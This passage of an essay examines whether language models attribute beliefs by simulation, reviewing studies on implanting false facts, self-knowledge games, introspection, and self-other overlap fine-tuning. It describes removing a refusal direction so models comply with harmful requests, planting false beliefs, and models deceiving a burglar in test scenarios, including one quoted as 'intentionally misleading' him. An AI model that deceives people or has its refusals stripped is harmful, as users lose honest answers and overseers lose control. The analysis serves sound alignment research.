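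Editing the weights often changed one consequence of the fact but not the others. Prompting worked until someone challenged the model. The documents produced beliefs that the model used when writing code for a smart oven and when making rough estimates several steps removed from the fact. The model mostly kept these beliefs when debating another model. In a further experiment, Qwen3-32B mentioned the usual advice to bake at 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

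The method works less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The claim that oats are nuts might be hard to implant for the same reason. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes specifically to distinguish implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. These detected most of the falsehoods, missing only the more plausible ones about recent events. The model may still have believed the falsehoods they detected, because the probes could have been detecting traces of the generated documents' distinctive style.

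Some of their questions come close to testing whether own beliefs and attributed beliefs change together. To estimate a bakery's equipment costs, the model has to predict what bakers do, and bakers presumably act on the temperature they think is right. But no baker in these questions has a belief that differs from the model's, so the model can answer from its own beliefs about ovens.

The documents also make it hard to extend the experiment to Priya. A textbook that says to bake cakes at 450°F will tend to mention bakers who set their ovens to that temperature. The model would then learn a claim about people along with the claim about cakes, and its answer about Priya could come from either. The experimenter could delete every passage that implies what anyone knows or does, but it is hard to explain the standard way to bake a cake without mentioning people who bake. An obscure scientific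 claim would be easier to separate from people's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues use one, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, but a good simulator wouldn't attribute that belief to Priya.

If the answer about Priya didn't change, the edit might have changed only the assistant's beliefs. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that if a language model simulates many agents, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit has changed. Priya's belief could therefore stay the same even if the model had no separate store of knowledge about what people infer. To test this, the experimenter could have the model continue an encyclopedia article about baking, with no assistant involved. If the article also gave 450°F, the new fact would have spread beyond the assistant, and Priya's unchanged belief would be stronger evidence of a separate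 store. The edit could still have failed to spread to Priya's belief for ordinary reasons, however. Hase and colleagues found that edits often fail to change related beliefs, even in small models trained on an artificial world where they could calculate what should change. The experimenter would therefore also need to ask about one of the model's own conclusions that takes just as many steps to reach.

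A newer method would greatly reduce the training this test needs. Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a separate training run for each fact or set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of different false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen, and counted an answer as a success only if the model used the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

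They also looked inside the model for words such as "false" and "mistaken" while it answered. These words appeared clearly when the original model read a false fact, but not when the trained model did. When a user pushed back, the trained model's beliefs were weaker than those from a separate training run. The evaluations test how the model itself uses the fact, not what it expects of others.

With such a model, an experimenter could ask about Priya with and without the fact, keeping the weights the same, and repeat this for hundreds of facts. The fact would be in the prompt, though, which brings back the problem that changing the weights was meant to avoid. If the model treats the tag as common knowledge, it should predict that Priya will conclude her oven is too cool. If it treats the tag as information available only to the model, it should predict that she will keep baking at 350°F, which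 would also be the right answer for a simulator.

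## Whether attributing beliefs to others depends on knowing one's own

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman's version of simulation theory requires a mindreader to know their own mental states by introspection, whereas Gordon's does not. If a language model attributes beliefs in Goldman's way, it should not be much better at telling what someone else believes than at telling what it believes itself. A model that worked in Gordon's way could be very good at identifying other people's beliefs even if it was very bad at identifying its own.

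The two versions therefore differ on one kind of result, in which a model identifies others' beliefs well but its own badly. The opposite result wouldn't help decide between them, because a model that recognises its own beliefs may still misjudge Noor's by simulating her from the wrong inputs.

### Having a belief and ascribing it to oneself

A dog that waits at the door at six o'clock presumably believes that its owner is about to come home, but it probably doesn't believe that it believes this. People, too, often have beliefs they don't know they have. According to *A cognitive account of belief*, most of a person's beliefs are unlikely to be conscious or reportable, and when someone's words and behaviour conflict, the behaviour may be better evidence of what they believe.

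The same distinction applies to a model reading about the swapped milk. If the model warns the guest with the nut allergy, it is using its reading of the text, that the pitcher holds almond milk. To ascribe this belief to itself, it would also have to represent that it takes the pitcher to hold almond milk. All simulation theorists require the simulator to have beliefs, or at least states that function like beliefs, but only Goldman also requires the simulator to ascribe them to itself.

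### A game about who knows what

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 language models on a text-based game for two teams of two. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are their opponents. Players put objects into containers, move them around, and walk in and out of the room. Players in the room notice everything that happens there, while those outside learn only who enters and leaves.

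At the end of each scenario, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the player answers, the model can ask or tell someone what is in a container, with a half-point penalty for either, or pass without penalty.

In the self-knowledge task, the model will have to answer. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box and "you" leave the room while the others stay. Ackerman counts asking B as correct because one of the others could have moved the apple since. If "you" never left, the model should pass. In the teammate-knowledge task, B will have to answer. If someone changed the contents while B was outside, the model should tell B, and if B is still in the room, it should pass. A model that always chose the same action would score 50 percent on either task.

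When models had to act immediately, none did notably better than chance on self-knowledge, although the best recent ones matched human players at judging what their teammate knew. When they could reason in writing first, the best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks, and several recent ones also reached human level on self-knowledge. The ten human players judged their own knowledge and that of others about equally well.

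Ackerman also writes that models older than GPT-5 fail every task if they have to act immediately. That is too strong, since GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 90 percent on teammate knowledge.

### The control questions

Perhaps the models understood who knew what but couldn't work out what to do about it. To check this, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. If the model's own player had left, the list gave what the container held at that point and added that things can happen while one is out. For another player with a belief about the container, it simply stated the belief. Seven of the more capable models took this test without written reasoning, and their average scores were:

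| Task | Ordinary story | List of who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| The teammate's knowledge | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| The teammate's true or false belief | 64.3 | 97.4 |

These models can evidently choose the right action once they have the list. In a second control, Ackerman kept the stories but asked one-word questions instead of having the models act:

| Question | Six capable models | Seven weakest models |
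|---|---|---|
| Does B know for certain what the container holds? | 95.0 | 86.4 |
| What does B (falsely) believe it holds? | 99.7 | 78.6 |
| Do you know for certain what it holds? | 61.5 | 73.8 |

The first column contains the paper's headline figures, which are averages over six models answering without written reasoning. Ackerman chose these models partly because they had already had some success in the game, so the figures don't describe language models in general. The weakest models also did better on the teammate's knowledge than on their own, but by 13 points instead of 34. They beat the capable models on the question about themselves, though it isn't obvious why.

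### Why the models may have failed

The scoring explains some of the failures in the game. Let $p$ be the probability that the apple is still in the box. If B answers truthfully, the expected gains are

$$\text{pass} = p, \qquad \text{ask} = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

Asking is therefore better only if $p$ is below one half. A player who thinks the apple is probably still there should pass, even if they know they can't be certain. The teammate task doesn't have this complication, because a B with a false belief will score nothing without help, so telling B gains half a point. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50 percent on self-knowledge in the game but 77.5 percent when Ackerman asked whether it knew for certain. It may often have recognised its own uncertainty and passed anyway.

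But this can't explain how GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered the direct question. They scored between 50 and 52.5 percent, about what they would get by always answering that they know.

Another difference between the tasks may matter more. The story describes the change that B missed when B has a false belief, but when the model's own information may be out of date, it describes at most who enters or leaves after "you" have gone, so the model has to consider an unmentioned change to the container. The rules state that the game won't describe such changes. But in most stories it is reasonable to assume that an apple hasn't moved if nobody mentions it moving. Ackerman prints a reasoning trace in which DeepSeek-R1 makes this assumption and passes.

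One could test this by telling the story from someone else's point of view. One would describe everything Alice sees, stop after she leaves the room, and ask the model whether she knows for certain what is in the box. If models did as badly with Alice as with "you", their difficulty would be in interpreting what the story leaves unsaid, not in representing themselves.

Children seem to have a similar difficulty. Ackerman cites a 2012 study by Michael Rohwer and colleagues in which children showed an analogous ability to recognise their own ignorance only after the age of five. Many children pass false-belief tasks before then. So if the language models' result refuted simulation theory for them, the children's result would presumably count against the theory for people too.

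Ackerman also varied how often the players' knowledge changed. More changes made models worse at tracking what others knew, whereas extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had small and inconsistent effects on models that acted immediately. When models reasoned in writing, the number of knowledge changes did not affect their performance on the self-knowledge task. Ackerman takes this as tentative evidence that models solve that task without tracking mental states as they go. If so, they use different methods for themselves and for others, which would be unexpected if both abilities relied on the same introspection.

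### Knowing, believing and looking at the box

Gordon's ascent routine could also explain the errors that Opus and Sonnet seem to make. In this routine, I find out whether I believe that the box holds an apple by considering the box. A model that used the same routine for "Do you know for certain what the box contains?" would find "apple" and wrongly answer yes.

Goldman has long objected that the routine can't distinguish states with the same content. *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection* explains his objection with a character called Gertrude, who has to draw different inferences depending on whether someone hopes, despairs or predicts that the Yankees will win. The content is the same each time, so she can't tell which attitude it is by thinking about the Yankees. Likewise, a player who knows that the box holds an apple and one who merely believes it both have an apple in mind.

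The six capable models thus do badly where Goldman would expect Gordon's routine to fail, yet they report B's false belief almost without error. This doesn't show that attributing beliefs requires no introspection, because introspection wouldn't help with the apple. The player's state of mind is the same whether or not someone has moved the apple, so the player can't tell by introspection whether the belief is out of date and has to think about who is still in the room.

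For Goldman, the relevant ability is recognising a state *as a belief*, which the self-knowledge task doesn't measure. The question "What do you believe the container holds?" would be a closer match to the question about B, but Ackerman's main results don't include it. It would probably be easy, since the model only has to name the last object it saw go in. Gordon's routine would therefore give the right answer too, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the model had recognised its state as a belief.

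### Claims to be conscious

Developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) investigated whether suppressing such claims also weakens theory of mind.

They used three small chat models, one from the Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family. In each, they looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and removed it as the model ran. If $\hat r$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the activation $x$ becomes

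$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top x).$$

In two dimensions, if $\hat r = (0, 1)$, an activation of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(3, 0)$. The models complied with 2 to 8 percent of harmful requests before this change and 77 to 100 percent after it.

They then rated themselves about 2.1 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when asked whether they were conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, or had a soul. Their accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +2.4 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The largest drop was close to the usual threshold for significance, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest loss.

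The models also gave higher ratings to the minds of things like mountains, the ocean and the wind (up 2.3 points) and scored higher on belief in God (up 2.9). Removing the direction may have made the models more willing to endorse claims that they would normally reject. That would change what the assistant says it believes, without necessarily giving it any new knowledge of itself.

To look for the same separation inside a model, Kim and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B before and after chat training. They computed three directions by subtracting average activations:

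- for safety, refusing a harmful request minus complying with it
- for mind attribution, affirming that something such as a robot or a cheetah has mental states minus denying it
- for theory of mind, correct answers about story characters minus incorrect ones

After chat training, the cosine between the safety and mind-attribution directions was lower by 0.167 on average, so the mind-attribution direction pointed further away from refusal. The cosine between the safety and theory-of-mind directions changed by only 0.001. Control questions about physical properties, such as a robot's durability instead of its consciousness, showed no significant shift.

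The control makes it likely that chat training treats mind attribution differently from other claims about the same things. But all the reported similarities are with the safety direction. Two directions perpendicular to it could be identical or perpendicular to each other, so the comparison doesn't show whether mind attribution and theory of mind share anything. The mind-attribution direction also comes from questions about chatbots, machines, nature and animals, none of which address the model as "you", so the internal evidence is not about self-attribution.

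We can attribute a belief to something without attributing experience to it. A chess player can say that a program thinks its queen is in danger, and plan accordingly, while being sure that the program feels nothing. Goldman's simulator has to recognise a state as the belief that the milk is safe, but can do so without any opinion about whether the state is conscious.

The question about agency comes closer, because it is about whether the model has "belief-like and desire-like states" that explain its actions. Its rating rose the most, by 2.9 points. But it doesn't cover which beliefs the model has. Kim and colleagues also found that models answered questions about their own consciousness much as they answered questions about chatbots in general. A model could do that by applying a general opinion about chatbots to itself, without inspecting its own states.

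### Whose belief "I believe" reports

In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues found a large difference between first-person and third-person beliefs. They gave 24 models 13,000 questions, some of them about statements that begin "I believe that" or "Mary believes that". Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises how much worse the models did when the belief was false:

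| Models | "I believe that..." | "Mary believes that..." |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |
| Earlier models | 38.6% | 15.5% |

*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the newer models correctly acknowledged 95 percent of false third-person beliefs but only 62.6 percent of false first-person ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy was over 90 percent on true first-person beliefs but 14.4 percent on false ones.

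The "I" in these prompts is the user, not the model. In an interview for Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 percent of their brains, and then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT replies that the claim is a myth, without saying what he believes. The belief is Zou's, so both kinds of prompt test beliefs the model attributes to someone else. The gap in performance is therefore between Mary and the user, and doesn't show that these models understand Mary better than themselves.

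Training models to correct users could easily produce this gap. A model has to register a user's claim to correct it, so a correction isn't much evidence that the model has lost track of the user's belief. Dolan reports that the researchers consider training for factual accuracy a likely cause. Wording also matters a good deal. When the question changed from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2 to 63.6 percent, perhaps because "really" invites a challenge.

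A simulation theorist might instead explain the gap as a failure of quarantine, in which the model's world knowledge leaks into the belief it attributes to the user. But that knowledge should then leak into Mary's belief as well, and in newer models it hardly does. The larger drop for Mary in older models fits this explanation better. Researchers could separate the explanations by testing the same models before chat training, or by presenting the user's sentence as a line from someone's letter. If the gap vanished in either case, the habit of correcting users would be the better explanation.

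### Whether models introspect at all

Goldman's account also requires the model to be able to introspect to some extent. Researchers usually test for *privileged access*, which a model has if it can report something about itself more accurately than an outside observer with the same evidence could.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe one positive result, in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the first model could succeed by self-simulation. If asked whether its reply to some question would be polite, for example, it could work out the reply and check whether it is polite, without monitoring its own processing or classifying any of its states. This is close to Gordon's idea of answering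 a question about oneself by doing the thinking the question is about.

Researchers also dispute whether a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from anything unique to self-prediction. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues argue that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model predicts itself well because nothing is more similar to it. This fits simulation theory. If a model predicts others by running its own process, its accuracy should depend on how much they resemble it, and should be highest when it predicts itself.

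The negative results are clearest for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low, then had other models judge it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models that wrote the sentences were no more accurate than the others. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes from this and other work that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

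Temperature is a poor stand-in for belief, since Goldman's account doesn't require a simulator to sense how randomly it picks words. But if models had no reliable way to recognise their own beliefs as beliefs either, their nearly perfect answers about B would have to come from something other than Goldman's kind of simulation. They could come from Gordon's kind, from rules about minds, or from looking up what B last saw.

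### A fairer test of Goldman's version

A better experiment would disable the components that a model needs in order to tell whether it believes a claim or is only supposing it, if researchers could find them. They would check that the model could still answer plain questions about milk, then ask it whether Noor thinks the guest can drink it. The model's answers about Noor should get worse if Goldman is right about how the model works, and should hardly change if Gordon is right.

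If they didn't change, Goldman's defenders could fairly reply that the model isn't simulating Noor at all, so the result doesn't count against his account of people. But they would be conceding that his version doesn't describe the model. The result wouldn't rule out simulation in general, because in Gordon's version the model also reasons from Noor's information as it would from its own.

The result would be equally hard for some theory-theorists to explain. Many of them think we learn what we believe by applying to ourselves the same theory of mind we apply to others. On that view, damage that removed a model's ability to recognise its own beliefs should usually have affected its answers about Noor too.

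## Self-other overlap fine-tuning and what it shows about belief attribution

Most of the experiments so far look for existing similarities between how a model deals with itself and how it deals with others. Another approach is to create such a similarity by training and see what changes. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) used what they call self-other overlap (SOO) fine-tuning to make three chat models process prompts about themselves and prompts about someone called Bob more alike. Afterwards, the models were much more likely to tell Bob the truth. If models attribute beliefs by simulation, the same training might change what they think Bob believes, but the paper contains only one small test of that.

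### The link with empathy

The researchers work at AE Studio, a software consultancy that spends its profits on AI alignment research, as its chief executive explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Biologically Inspired AI Alignment*. The podcast's host introduces the method by saying that people cooperate well partly because they model others with the same processes they use to model themselves, which is more or less simulation theory.

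Carauleanu and colleagues start from research on empathy. They define self-other overlap as how similar a model's internal representations are when it reasons about itself and about others in similar contexts. They cite brain studies in which people who had performed extreme acts of altruism showed more overlap in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits, who are more likely to deceive, showed less overlap in response to pain. The researchers infer that overlap may affect how likely someone is to deceive, and that increasing it in a model might make the model more honest.

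These brain studies are about pain and distress, not beliefs. A successful liar must track what the victim knows, so someone who feels little when seeing another's pain may still be very good at attributing beliefs. Overlap in a brain region is also hard to interpret, because the region can respond to felt and observed pain with quite different patterns of activity.

### How the training works

The training data consists of pairs of prompts. In one, "you" want to steal an item and would have to suggest one room to yourself. In the other, Bob wants to steal the item and you would have to suggest one room to Bob. The researchers wrote three template pairs and varied the item.

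The model processes both prompts, and the loss compares what the attention heads put out at one chosen layer. If this output has $d$ numbers, the loss is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

Suppose the output has only three numbers, and the first indicates whom the suggestion is for. The prompt about "you" gives (1, 3, 2) and the prompt about Bob gives (−1, 3, 1). The differences are 2, 0 and 1, so the loss is (4 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 1.67. If training halves each difference, for example by moving the outputs to (0.5, 3, 1.75) and (−0.5, 3, 1.25), the loss falls by three quarters, to about 0.42.

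The loss is zero whenever the two outputs are equal, whatever their values. The model could reach zero loss by coming to treat Bob as it treats itself, which is what the researchers want. It could also do so by coming to treat itself as it treats Bob, or by outputting zeros for both.

To reduce the compute needed for training, the researchers froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, which change the tokens that attention heads attend to and the information they copy from them. They computed the loss at layer 19 in Mistral-7B, layer 20 in Gemma-2-27B and layer 57 in CalmeRys-78B. Later layers can't affect the loss, so they process information about Bob with the same weights as before, but they receive different input.

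The two prompts in each training pair differ only in who wants the item and who receives the suggestion. They don't describe what is in any room, and nobody in them is mistaken or lacks information. Any effect on belief attribution would therefore be a side effect.

### Lying to a burglar

To test for deception, Carauleanu and colleagues adapted a scenario by Thilo Hagendorff. The prompt tells the model that "you" are in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap item, such as a plastic fork, and another contains an expensive one, such as an espresso machine. Only you know which room holds which item, and both of you want to steal the expensive one. Bob asks where it is, and the model has to say which room it would point out to him. Pointing out the room with the cheap item counts as deception.

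They trained each model five times with different random seeds and tested every trained version on 250 variations of the scenario. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers:

| Model | Before training | Told to be honest | After SOO fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

These effects are large for so little training. All fifteen runs together took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor. The models also kept most of their general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of chat performance scored out of 10, Mistral rose from 7.26 to 7.30, while Gemma fell from 8.81 to 8.40 and CalmeRys from 8.96 to 8.50.

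The middle column shows an odd result: adding "Please be honest to Bob" to the start of the prompt made no difference to the two larger models and almost none to Mistral. The order of the rooms may explain this. In every deception scenario printed in the paper, the room with the cheap object comes first, both in the story and in the question. A model that always chose the first option would count as 100 percent deceptive, even when asked to be honest. If training then made it favor the second option, it would seem to have become honest.

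The order of the rooms can't fully explain Mistral's results. Mistral was allowed to explain its answers, and in one case before training it wrote that it was "intentionally misleading" Bob and wanted him to believe there was something valuable in the bedroom. Gemma and CalmeRys had to answer with only the name of a room, so their answers contain no such clue. Reversing the order of the rooms in half the questions would show how much of the effect depends on that order.

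Even before fine-tuning, Mistral's tendency to deceive depended on the wording of the prompt. It deceived Bob more often than chance only when the researchers told it to begin its answer with "I would". When they asked which room it would "mention" to Bob instead of which it would recommend, the deception rate fell from 73.6 to 53.6 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

Mistral's explanations after training don't read as if it had decided to be honest. In one, it points out the dining room, where the espresso machine is, and adds that the fork in the bedroom is "a decoy to mislead others." The paper prints only two of these explanations, and both mention a decoy, though nothing in the story suggests one.

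### Transfer to other stories

The training still reduced deception when the burglar scenario was changed slightly. Carauleanu and colleagues tested all seven combinations of changes to the burglar's name and the wording of the goal and question. On average, the training lowered the rate of deceptive answers from 57 to 12 percent in Mistral, from 98 to 10 percent in Gemma and from 100 to less than 1 percent in CalmeRys.

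Two other scenarios differ more from the original. In Treasure Hunt, Bob asks for a hint about where the treasure is. In Escape Room, he asks which room might have the key. After training, Gemma and CalmeRys never deceived him in Treasure Hunt and deceived him less than 7 percent of the time in Escape Room. Mistral still deceived him 99.7 percent of the time in Treasure Hunt and 59.2 percent in Escape Room.

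If training had taught Mistral to treat Bob as it treats itself, it should also have been more honest with him about the treasure. The larger models may have learned something more general, but these scenarios still closely resemble the first. Each has two rooms, and the second always contains the thing both parties want.

Carauleanu and colleagues had presented an earlier version of the work at a NeurIPS workshop, with different figures for Mistral. In that version, training reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the next word on the two prompts, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and didn't target any internal layer. The two versions compare as follows:

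| Mistral-7B | Workshop version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| What training makes alike | Predictions for the next word | Attention output at layer 19 |
| Deception, burglar scenario (%) | 95.2 → 15.9 | 73.6 → 17.3 |
| Deception, Treasure Hunt (%) | 98.4 → 57.8 | 100 → 99.7 |
| Deception, Escape Room (%) | 100 → 94.6 | 98.8 → 59.2 |
| Mean squared difference inside the model | 0.107 → 0.048 | 0.107 → 0.078 |

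The different starting rates in the burglar scenario may come from a change in the prompt. The last row is more surprising because the method that targeted only the model's output made its internal activations more alike than the method that targeted the activations. Yet both methods reduced deception to about the same level in the burglar scenario, and each transferred better than the other to one of the two new stories, so more overlap did not reliably mean more honesty.

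On AE Studio's website, Carauleanu and colleagues write that their method produces changes in how the model processes information about self and others, "not just surface-level behavioral changes". The activations did change, but almost any fine-tuning would change them. It is harder to show that the models became more honest *because* their representations of themselves and Bob became more alike.

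### How much overlap the training produced

To measure overlap after training, the researchers used 52 new pairs of prompts. They averaged the squared differences between the two prompts' activations across the MLP layers, which process each position separately. The difference fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. In Gemma it was 0.527 both before and after training.

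Gemma's rate of deceptive answers had fallen by 91 percentage points without any measurable increase in overlap in these layers. Carauleanu and colleagues then looked at Gemma's attention layers, where the average difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. They present this as evidence of overlap, but the average includes the layer they had trained, and they chose this measure after the original one had shown no change. The evidence would be more convincing if they had reported both measures for all three models.

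The measure exaggerates the changes because it squares the differences. The typical difference between the activations is the square root of the figure, and it shrank by about 15 percent in Mistral and about 27 percent in CalmeRys. In the example with three numbers, even halving the differences left the first number positive for "you" and negative for Bob, so a later layer could still distinguish them perfectly. Most of what distinguishes self from other in the real models also seems to have survived.

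The mean squared difference could fall for reasons unrelated to self and other. If the activations became smaller, all the differences between them would shrink, including those between Bob and Oliver or between a fork and an espresso machine. The researchers could check this by measuring such pairs too, and by dividing each difference by the size of the activations.

### An agent that stops noticing the other

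Carauleanu and colleagues also applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Two simulated agents, blue and red, move around a flat area with a real goal and a fake one. Only blue has information about which goal is real, so red follows blue. The researchers first trained blue by rewarding it for luring red to the fake goal, and blue learned to go there first when red was following.

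They then continued training with the same reward but added a new loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{MSE}(A_{\text{self}}, A_{\text{other}}) + \text{MSE}(v_{\text{current}}, v_{\text{baseline}})$$

MSE is the mean squared difference. $A_{\text{self}}$ contains the activations of blue's network when red is out of sight, and $A_{\text{other}}$ contains its activations after the researchers edit the same observation to put red in view. The second term keeps blue's velocity $v$ close to that of the original deceptive agent, so that training for overlap doesn't ruin blue's other abilities.

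After 10,000 episodes, blue behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. It moved towards the fake goal with red in view less often than the deceptive agent did, for most of the thresholds the researchers used to define such a move. The researchers could also use overlap to identify which of the original agents was deceptive, with 94 percent accuracy over 100 to 500 episodes and perfect accuracy over longer periods.

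A simpler description is that this loss penalises blue for reacting to the presence of red. An agent that reacts less to red will deceive it less, because luring someone requires noticing whether they are following. The honest agent had no incentive to pay attention to red, which would explain why its activations changed less when red appeared. Blue could just as well be ignoring red as representing itself and red alike. If it is ignoring red, it is a poor model for an agent that understands others by putting itself in their place.

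### Where Bob thinks the object is

Carauleanu and colleagues wrote a scenario called Perspectives to test whether the language models could still tell themselves from Bob. "You" and Bob are contestants on a game show. You find an object in one room, and Bob finds the same kind of object in another. He mentions the one he saw, then leaves. The host then asks where Bob thinks the object is.

Before training, all three models answered every question correctly. Afterwards, Mistral and Gemma still did, and CalmeRys was right 95.2 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that training didn't fully erase the models' distinction between themselves and Bob. That seems right, since a model that had fully lost this distinction would probably name its own room at least some of the time.

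But this isn't a false-belief task, because Bob correctly believes there is an object in the room he explored. A model can answer by finding the only room the story links to Bob, or by picking the last room mentioned. There is also no matching version in which Bob sees the object in your room, so the task doesn't test whether a model changes its answer when his information changes. Noor's story is much more demanding, because the model has to give an outdated answer in one version and the current one in the other.

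CalmeRys showed the largest fall in deception and also made the only errors. The errors could be the first signs of the model attributing its own information to Bob. The paper doesn't report whether the wrong answers named the model's own room, so we can't tell.

To deceive Bob in the burglar scenario, the model has to take into account that he doesn't know where the espresso machine is and will believe what it tells him. If training made the model treat its own knowledge as Bob's, lying would seem pointless because he would already know. That would be an effect on belief attribution. If training instead made the model treat Bob's wish to have the machine as its own, it would send him to the right room without any change in what it takes him to know. The training prompts mention wishes but not knowledge, which makes the second explanation more likely. Asking the model directly before and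 after training, for example "Does Bob know what is in the dining room?", would help distinguish the two and take very little extra work.

### Three readings of the result

The fall in deception is compatible with at least three accounts of what changed.

On the *shared process* reading, the model uses one process for itself and for others, and training made that process run more similarly in the two cases. This is the reading that would interest simulation theorists. If the process also handles beliefs, training should weaken the quarantine that keeps Noor's information separate from the model's own, and the model should more often answer that she thinks the pitcher holds almond milk. Its answers in the true-belief version shouldn't suffer, because there her belief matches the model's. A defender could reply that training might make the steps of the process more alike without mixing up the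 information they start from. Then the answers about Noor wouldn't change, and a false-belief task couldn't detect the effect.

On the *weakened marker* reading, the model takes less account of whom a recommendation is for, but only when it makes recommendations, so it should still attribute beliefs as well as before. It might also give itself worse recommendations, since the loss is the same whether it treats Bob like itself or itself like Bob.

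On the *learned answer* reading, the model has learned to name the room with the coveted object. The training prompts contain no answers, but a model asked to suggest a room to itself presumably prepares to name the one with that object. Training it to process the prompt about Bob more like the prompt about itself could therefore teach the habit indirectly. This reading would explain the result on the decoy story, where Mistral names the right room but doesn't give the reason an honest person would.

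The habit could also interfere with some false-belief tasks but not others. Suppose Bob sees the espresso machine in the dining room and leaves, and someone then moves it to the bedroom. A model with the habit would tend to say that Bob thinks it is in the bedroom. This would look like an egocentric error, although the model would only be naming the room where the machine is. The question about Noor's milk involves no rooms and no coveted object, so the habit shouldn't affect it.

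| Question after training | Shared process | Weakened marker | Learned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which milk does Noor think is in the pitcher? | More often "almond" | No change | No change |
| Where does Bob think the moved espresso machine is? | More often its new place | No change | More often its new place |
| Which room would you suggest to yourself? | The one with the machine | Possibly the wrong one | The one with the machine |

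The Perspectives scenario can't distinguish between these readings. The desired object is in both rooms, so the habit wouldn't lead a model to prefer the wrong room. The game show also involves no recommendation, so a marker that matters only for recommendations would have no effect.

Changing what Bob wants would also help. If he asks where to find the plastic fork, an honest model should direct him to it, while a model that has learned to name the room with the valuable object will send him to the espresso machine. A model that can no longer keep its goals apart from Bob's might also send him there, so the test is best at ruling out the intended form of the shared process reading, in which the model gives Bob the advice it would act on in his position.

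### Training without self and other

The most important missing control is ordinary training on honest answers. The researchers compared their method with an instruction to be honest, but it isn't surprising that changing the weights has more effect than adding a sentence to the prompt. A fairer comparison would train the same models to name the correct room, using the same number of training steps and the same added weights. If this reduced deception as much and transferred equally well to Treasure Hunt and Escape Room, there would be little reason to think that self-other overlap was responsible.

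Other work shows that models can become more honest without such pairing. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) includes a fine-tuning method that trains a model's activations towards the difference between honest and dishonest examples. It made small Llama and Qwen models more honest on MASK, an honesty benchmark, although steering the models as they ran worked better. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), researchers averaged the difference between an agent's activations in honest and deceptive runs and added it when the agent seemed likely to deceive. Deceptive outcomes fell from 50 to 27 percent, but 13 of 48 runs that had been honest without the intervention didn't stay honest with it.

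Neither experiment used the burglar scenario, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. Still, given these results, a fall in deception isn't enough to conclude that a model's representations of itself and others were involved. SOO fine-tuning may be acting on the same internal distinction between honest and deceptive answers in a different way.

As a second control, the researchers could pair prompts about Bob with prompts about Alice, instead of prompts about the model itself, and train the model to process them alike. If it became just as honest with Bob, the overlap between *self* and other wouldn't be the important part. They could also train on the original self-other pairs while holding one side of each pair fixed. Changing only the activations for Bob should make the model treat him more like itself, whereas changing only the activations for "you" should make it treat itself more like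 Bob. If both reduced deception equally, the intended explanation would be in doubt.

### The sandwich objection

The researcher Steven Byrnes objects that a useful assistant must not confuse itself with its user. If someone asks an AI for a sandwich, it should make one for that person, not start wanting a sandwich itself or make one and keep it. Almost every request relies on the AI's ability to tell itself apart from its user, and the more thoroughly a method removes the difference between self and other, the more it threatens that ability.

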